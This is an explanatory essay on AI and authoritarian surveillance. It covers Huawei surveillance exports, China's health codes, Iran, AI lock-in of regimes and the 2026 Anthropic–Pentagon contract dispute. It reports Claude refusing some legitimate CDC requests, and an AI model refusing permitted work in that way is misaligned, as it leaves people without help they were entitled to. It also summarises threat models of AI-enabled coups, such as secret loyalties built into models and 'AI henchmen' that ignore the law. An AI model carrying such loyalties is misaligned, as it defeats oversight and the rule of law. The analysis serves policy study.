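Critics usually worry that people who get used to monitoring will stop objecting to it. On this evidence, monitoring may also stop affecting how those people behave. But someone who goes back to ignoring everyday rules may still be too frightened to join a protest, so the finding doesn't show that surveillance stops protecting the government.

Surveillance might even encourage dissent. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a mathematical model in which a government doesn't know how unhappy people are and watches them before deciding whether to repress. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can frighten them into silence. But if they also have public information about how bad things are, they have a reason to act together, because they know the government is watching and want it to notice the problem. When they coordinate,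 the government learns less from watching them and, in the model, represses less on average.

The model contains no data, so it shows only that this could happen. *State Surveillance Can Strengthen Opposition to Authoritarian Regimes* (Krakowski, 2022) discusses research suggesting that it sometimes does happen, and that being watched can drive people to protest in the streets.

### Exports to other governments

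Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, studied 153 projects worth about $1.6 billion by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used data from countries without one to estimate what would have happened without the project.

In autocracies, the projects increased internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring, each by about 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for political posts rose by about 10% of the gap. Democracies showed no clear or consistent effect, and those with strong courts, independent media and active civil groups seemed to be the best protected.

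Huawei engineers helped Ugandan police track the location and intercept the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, the main challenger to President Yoweri Museveni. Such help matters because some governments struggle to use the surveillance equipment they buy.

The results depend on experts' ratings of each country, and an expert might assume that a government close to China has become more repressive. Carter and Carter tested for this bias by looking at Chinese aid and weapons sales, which had no similar effect on the ratings. Huawei keeps many contracts secret, so some of the comparison countries may have had its technology, which would make the true effects larger than the estimates.

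The study measures repression but doesn't test whether repression keeps governments in power. Tunisia under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali was one of the largest recipients of Huawei projects, and protesters overthrew him in 2011.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that trying to predict dissent can itself destabilise a regime. They call the choice of a threshold for flagging people "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" because false alarms and missed opponents both hurt the regime politically. When the authorities punish innocent people, citizens learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe. Opponents whom the system misses can organise while the ruler believes all is calm.

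Monitoring software that can act without human approval repeats its errors across a whole country. Most of its alerts are false because dissidents are rare, but if officials check every one, the system loses much of the speed that made it attractive. Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it when people get angry.

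Their main example is China's health codes, the phone apps that controlled people's movements during the pandemic. A green code let someone travel and enter public places, while a red one could confine them to their home. Some people got red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In November 2022, protests against Covid controls broke out in several cities, and demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything the authorities could ban. On December 7, the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some protesters.

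These events show that a government with extensive surveillance can fail to prevent protests in many places at once, and can change policy afterwards. They don't show that errors in the health codes caused the protests. The codes estimated the risk of infection, not disloyalty, and even a perfectly accurate code would have enforced lockdowns that many people hated. The government gave up an unpopular policy but stayed in power, and it could still pursue individual protesters.

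The best-known abuse of the codes was deliberate, not a calibration error. In 2022, after a corruption scandal, customers of rural banks in Henan province tried to withdraw their savings and planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' codes red to stop them from travelling. The officials already knew whom they wanted to stop, so they didn't need to predict anything. Anastasopoulos and Lian think Henan matters because it showed the public how easily officials could misuse the codes.

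They argue that this kind of exposure matters because much of the power of surveillance is a bluff. People obey because they might be watched, and may stop once they see the system fail. This is one way to explain the fading compliance that Chen and Zhan found. Advertising surveillance to keep up the bluff can also make people feel worse. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a study based on a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, people who learned more about digital control felt slightly more negative emotion and much less positive emotion.

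Iran's government responded to the protests that began in 2022 by installing AI cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women continued to defy it. They also write that the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining the largest protests since 1979, which took place in all 31 provinces in January 2026. By their account, the government survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

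Iran is good evidence that cameras don't guarantee obedience, but weak evidence for the calibration dilemma. A woman with uncovered hair is visibly breaking the dress code, and when many women do so, most alerts can be correct. The government more likely struggled to punish so many people, or to deter women who had decided to accept the risk. Nobody knows how many more women would have defied the dress code without the cameras. The cameras' failure to prevent a national uprising is also little evidence of how well systems designed to find its organisers would work.

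Such cases can also mislead because protests that surveillance failed to prevent are easier to see than those it prevented. A protest that never happened because police had detained its organisers may leave no trace. The Chinese studies of unrest are more informative because they compare many places, including quiet ones.

Rulers may also be able to reduce errors caused by false reports from their own officials. The Population Studies and Training Center (2026) at Brown University describes Zhang's research on governments that track their agents by GPS and automate their reporting. Zhang finds that this reduces shirking and helps prevent protests. It is also cheaper than watching the whole population, and the public accepts it more readily. GPS can confirm that an officer patrolled a street, but not that the officer's report about the people there is accurate.

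False positives also seem to constrain a ruler much less when the innocent people flagged belong to a minority with little support from everyone else. In Xinjiang, officials sent thousands of flagged people to camps in a single week, and the campaign continued. In 2022, when pandemic controls had angered people across China, including many in the Han majority, the government relented within weeks of the protests.

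## Could automated authoritarian control become permanent, and what would prevent it?

The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years, but a mutiny, a war or a weak heir could still end its rule. Stable authoritarian control means unaccountable rule that the usual causes of a regime's fall can no longer end. It differs from total surveillance, because a government could watch everyone and still lose an election, while a ruler with a loyal army might be safe without watching many people.

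Automated authoritarian rule wouldn't have to last forever to do permanent damage. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's test, which is to ask what prospects humanity would have once the regime ended. If people were far more likely to die out than to recover, the regime would be an existential catastrophe. If their chances were still intact, it would be only "a dark age in our story".

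### Why totalitarian governments fell

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how totalitarian governments ended. Such governments try to remake how people behave and think. He notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which mainly want to stay in power, have been much more durable.

Only military defeat removed the Nazis. In the Soviet Union and China, Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Harder-line colleagues removed Khrushchev, but as they aged they struggled to find reliable veterans of the Stalin years to lead the party. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his reforms went further and further until the state collapsed. Caplan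 doesn't think economic failure explains these changes, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

Caplan thinks the successors lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact with the outside world, but then it falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, since there would be no other country to envy or fear. So he worries that alarm about global dangers, such as environmental collapse, could lead countries to unite under a government that later turns totalitarian.

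Caplan expected better surveillance to make little difference. Soviet leaders after Stalin already kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real danger to them came from secret doubters inside the party. He worried more about technologies that could solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose doubters, genetic screening for obedience, and drugs that keep a leader alive indefinitely.

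Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. He would raise the estimate to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall at all. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, since a higher chance would push the overall estimate above 5%. He calls the estimate guesswork, and he has few cases to learn from, since he counts the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one.

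A later overview by 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years, which is about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly, so the two estimates are compatible.

### What AI would add

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do intellectual work at least as well as people could preserve a set of goals almost indefinitely. The founders of a regime would store a detailed description of their goals in many places, and error-correcting software would repair any copy that changed. AI systems with those goals would run the army, the police and the economy, and they would test that each new system had the same goals before it replaced an old one. If no rival was strong enough to destroy it, the regime could last for millions of years.

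The three claim that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely. It requires that people can reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and that somebody already has enough power to set up the institution.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a small group might seize power, even in a democracy. Anyone seizing a country has so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. The report describes three ways AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. Developers could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government or army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons.

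### Testing the argument

Put together, the case for permanent control has three premises:

1. Authoritarian regimes fall through revolt, defection by the people who enforce their orders, failed succession, bad information or outside pressure.
2. AI could close each of these routes.
3. Once all of them are closed, recovery is unlikely.

The list in the first premise comes from regimes run by people, and a regime run by AI could fail in new ways. For example, its systems might all make the same mistake at once or pursue goals the ruler never intended. These failures wouldn't necessarily make anyone freer, but because they are possible, closing the five known routes may not be enough to keep a ruler in power.

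AI could make revolt harder by finding organisers before a protest grows, as face recognition seems to do in China. It helps much less once millions of people are on the streets. Iran's government needed gunmen to survive in January 2026, so preventing a successful revolt depends heavily on whether gunmen obey orders.

Defection is therefore probably the most important route, and AI could change it more than any other. If machines can guard buildings, disperse crowds and make arrests, a ruler no longer has to worry that soldiers will side with the crowd. People still do most of this work in 2026. Even a fully automated force would need engineers and administrators, who could also defect. An administrator who controlled an automated army might be able to stage a coup alone, whereas a general needs thousands of followers. So AI could make an individual dictator easier to overthrow, although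 whoever took over might be just as unaccountable.

80,000 Hours suggests that a ruler could solve the succession problem by leaving an AI in charge. But he couldn't correct the AI after his death, so he would have to trust it completely, and developers can't yet verify what goals a model has learned. If he handed over power while still alive, he would risk losing it early. Other members of the elite, who might hope to succeed him, would also have good reason to sabotage the plan.

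Fear makes dictators badly informed. Caplan cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and explains that warning such a ruler of a looming disaster can look like disloyalty. An AI system has no career to protect and could read sensors and accounts directly. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that it would still learn from data that frightened people produce. Citizens pretend to be content, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, and local officials report whatever their superiors want to see. This objection is convincing for loyalty, but less so for harvests or troop movements, which can be checked by satellite.

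An AI lead could also protect a regime from foreign powers, or let it conquer them. Caplan, in a footnote, thought modern communications would stop any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that only a few firms produce the most advanced chips and models, though Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download. Caplan's objection is strongest if a lead of a few months is worth little, but a short lead might be decisive if AI speeds up research enough. And a regime that wants only to keep control of its own country doesn't need a lead over everyone, because nuclear weapons already make some governments very hard to remove from outside.

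The third premise can be tested with arithmetic. The average dictatorship had a 3.7% risk of collapse each year between 2001 and 2017, according to the study by Frantz and colleagues. The table shows how long a regime could expect to last if its annual risk stayed constant.

| Annual risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 2% | Practically zero |
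| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |

To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would have to cut its annual risk of falling to about a fiftieth of the recent average and keep it there. Closing most of the routes would not be enough. If the five routes contributed equally to the risk, closing four of them would still leave a risk of 0.74% a year, which would give the regime a 48% chance of surviving a century but only a 0.06% chance of surviving a millennium.

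But the routes are not independent. An army of obedient machines could deal with both revolt and defection, and perhaps with succession, so a single technology might reduce the risk much more than this calculation suggests. Even so, AI seems far more likely to help a dictatorship survive for a century than to make one permanent, though the difference might not matter much to the people living under it.

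### Does the calibration dilemma survive better AI?

Anastasopoulos and Lian call a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". They think rulers will have to choose between false alarms and missed opponents no matter how much AI improves.

Their argument rests partly on how rare dissidents are, but cheap follow-up checks would largely eliminate the false alarms that this rarity causes. In the earlier example, a scan of a million people with 99% accuracy flagged 99 of the 100 real targets and 9,999 innocent people. A second check that is equally accurate and makes independent errors would still flag 98 of those targets but only 100 of the innocent people. A third such check would leave 97 targets and one innocent person.

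Checks are unlikely to make separate mistakes if they all use the same phone records. To get independent evidence, police might have to search a home or question a neighbour, which requires staff and warns the suspect. A prediction about someone's politics is also unlikely to be 99% accurate. But the ratio of false alarms to real targets does not protect anyone by itself, because better AI can still make it much smaller.

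Fear may also work despite false alarms. In the example, almost everyone the system flags is innocent, but someone who organises opposition has a 99% chance of being flagged, while someone who stays at home has a 1% chance. A frightened citizen will care about that difference, not about the share of flags that are right.

Anastasopoulos and Lian support their view that such fear is partly a bluff by citing research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. But the participants were choosing whether to use an algorithm's forecasts, while someone who sees a police algorithm make a mistake can't simply ignore the police.

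Some rulers accept huge numbers of false positives. Stalin's government killed and imprisoned millions of people, many of whom were no threat to it, and he stayed in power until he died. False positives hardly threaten a ruler if the people they anger can't do anything about it, as in Xinjiang. They would therefore be less of a political risk if AI prevented revolt and defection.

The dilemma should therefore persist in a weaker form. People will keep adapting, and mistakes will still hurt a ruler who depends on public consent or human police. But the dilemma limits stable control only while some of the other routes remain open, so it can't be the main reason to expect such control to fail.

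### Whom a regime needs to watch

A regime can be secure without monitoring everyone. If one person in 10,000 is willing and able to organise opposition, a country of 100 million would have 10,000 such people. Tracking a phone and having AI read the results costs about $35 for 28 days on the estimates given earlier, so following all 10,000 for a year would cost less than $5 million. The state would still have to find them, which is easier if it can look up anyone's records, but it could leave most people's records unopened for years.

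Even universal monitoring is not enough to make authoritarian control permanent. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. The government still fell in 1989, after its security forces held back from shooting at crowds in Leipzig and the Soviet Union declined to send troops. The government knew a great deal about its opponents, but it could no longer rely on the security forces and the foreign ally that had kept it in power.

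Ankle tags have never spread to the general public, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a system that stays narrow can still be dangerous if a worse government inherits it. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials recorded residents' religion in population registers for ordinary administrative purposes, and the German occupiers used those registers to find Jews. Inherited systems can also be put to benign use. South Africa's elected governments used the fingerprint system they inherited to pay welfare grants.

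Sania and colleagues identify the reuse of administrative data for policing and political punishment as one of the main ways AI systems help authoritarian practices. They found this in democracies as well as autocracies. When a democracy combines its databases, even for a good reason, its future governments inherit the combined data, including the least trustworthy of them.

### Safeguards that keep the routes open

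Keeping databases separate, and deleting records that officials no longer need, makes it harder for a new government to find its opponents. Britain destroyed the register behind its identity cards, so a later government that wanted one would have to rebuild it. The protection is temporary, because a determined government can collect the data again or buy software that joins separate databases. But enrolling a population takes years, during which people can object, sue or vote.

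Keeping databases separate can also weaken oversight. Sania and colleagues warn that fragmented systems spread responsibility among so many agencies and companies that nobody is accountable for the whole. Flock's network of local cameras seems to be an example. Separate databases work better if one regulator can inspect all of them.

An expiry date forces a government to justify a power again before it can continue. This should help most with powers that governments adopt in a crisis. Israel's government, however, kept renewing its short-term phone-tracking powers until the Supreme Court intervened. An expiry date is probably more useful if the legislature must vote to renew the power and officials must delete the data when the power lapses. Neither rule would stop a ruler who already controls the legislature.

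Requiring human officials to approve arrests, detention and the use of force preserves the chance that some of them will refuse, but approval can become a formality. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by the Lavender system before approving it. Officials need enough time and evidence to disagree, and protection from punishment if they do. Even then, many will obey, as Iran's security forces did, but rulers are restrained by not knowing in advance how many will.

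If machines do replace officials, developers could design the machines to refuse illegal orders too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their user orders it, particularly in government and other high-stakes work. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their boss and indifferent to the law. The threat of prison may deter a human official from carrying out an illegal order, but it doesn't deter an AI agent. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

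A ruler could get round AI agents that refuse illegal orders by changing the law. The agents would also help with harmful things that are already legal. For instance, an agent that accepted the American government's view of the law would help analyse location data that agencies had bought without a warrant. A government with full control of a model could also retrain it to obey. But changing the law or retraining a model takes time and other people's help, and some of those people could resist or warn the public.

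There is a little evidence that built-in refusals can restrain a government agency, and that they can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The model refused some of the agency's requests, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble attempts at misuse. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

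### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI supplier can also limit by contract what a government does with the supplier's AI. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) tested how effective such a limit is. The fullest public account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

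American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

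That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, Anthropic said that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law was not enough. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

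The Pentagon held that the elected government decides how to use its tools, within the law, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. In a war, that could get people killed. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

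On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use a wartime production law to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The supply chain risk designation became formal on March 3. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

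The Pentagon used two laws for the designation, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). The table combines the court order with reports from Axios (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), MeriTalk, and Stanciuc (*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
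|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A 2010 law on sensitive defence systems | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation while the case continued | April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: the designation was illegal | September 25: the designation was legal, by two votes to one |
| What happened next | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

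The California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic might have a secret way into installed models, and had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. It argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. The judge stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not use national security as an excuse to punish a critic.

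Judges in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, they refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a conflict. At a hearing in May, a lawyer for Anthropic argued that Hegseth should have tried less drastic measures, such as not buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

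Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September decision, which held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its models. This may be consistent with the facts in California, because Anthropic can't alter a model the Pentagon has installed but does train each new one.

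Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when there is no sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

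Both courts ruled on how far the government can go in punishing a supplier that forbids mass surveillance, but neither had to decide whether a supplier may forbid it. If the Washington ruling stands, other companies have good reason to avoid such terms. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still buy AI from someone else, and Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

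The government also has a point about accountability, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive. A law against mass surveillance with AI would meet that objection and apply equally to every supplier's customers, but Congress would have to pass it. Until then, a supplier's refusal can usefully delay a government's plans and draw public attention to them, even if it can't prevent them.

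Anthropic's limit on surveillance also covered only Americans. Its terms already allowed the Pentagon to analyze foreign intelligence and do some intelligence collection. Even if the Pentagon had accepted those terms, people in other countries would have had much less protection than Americans.
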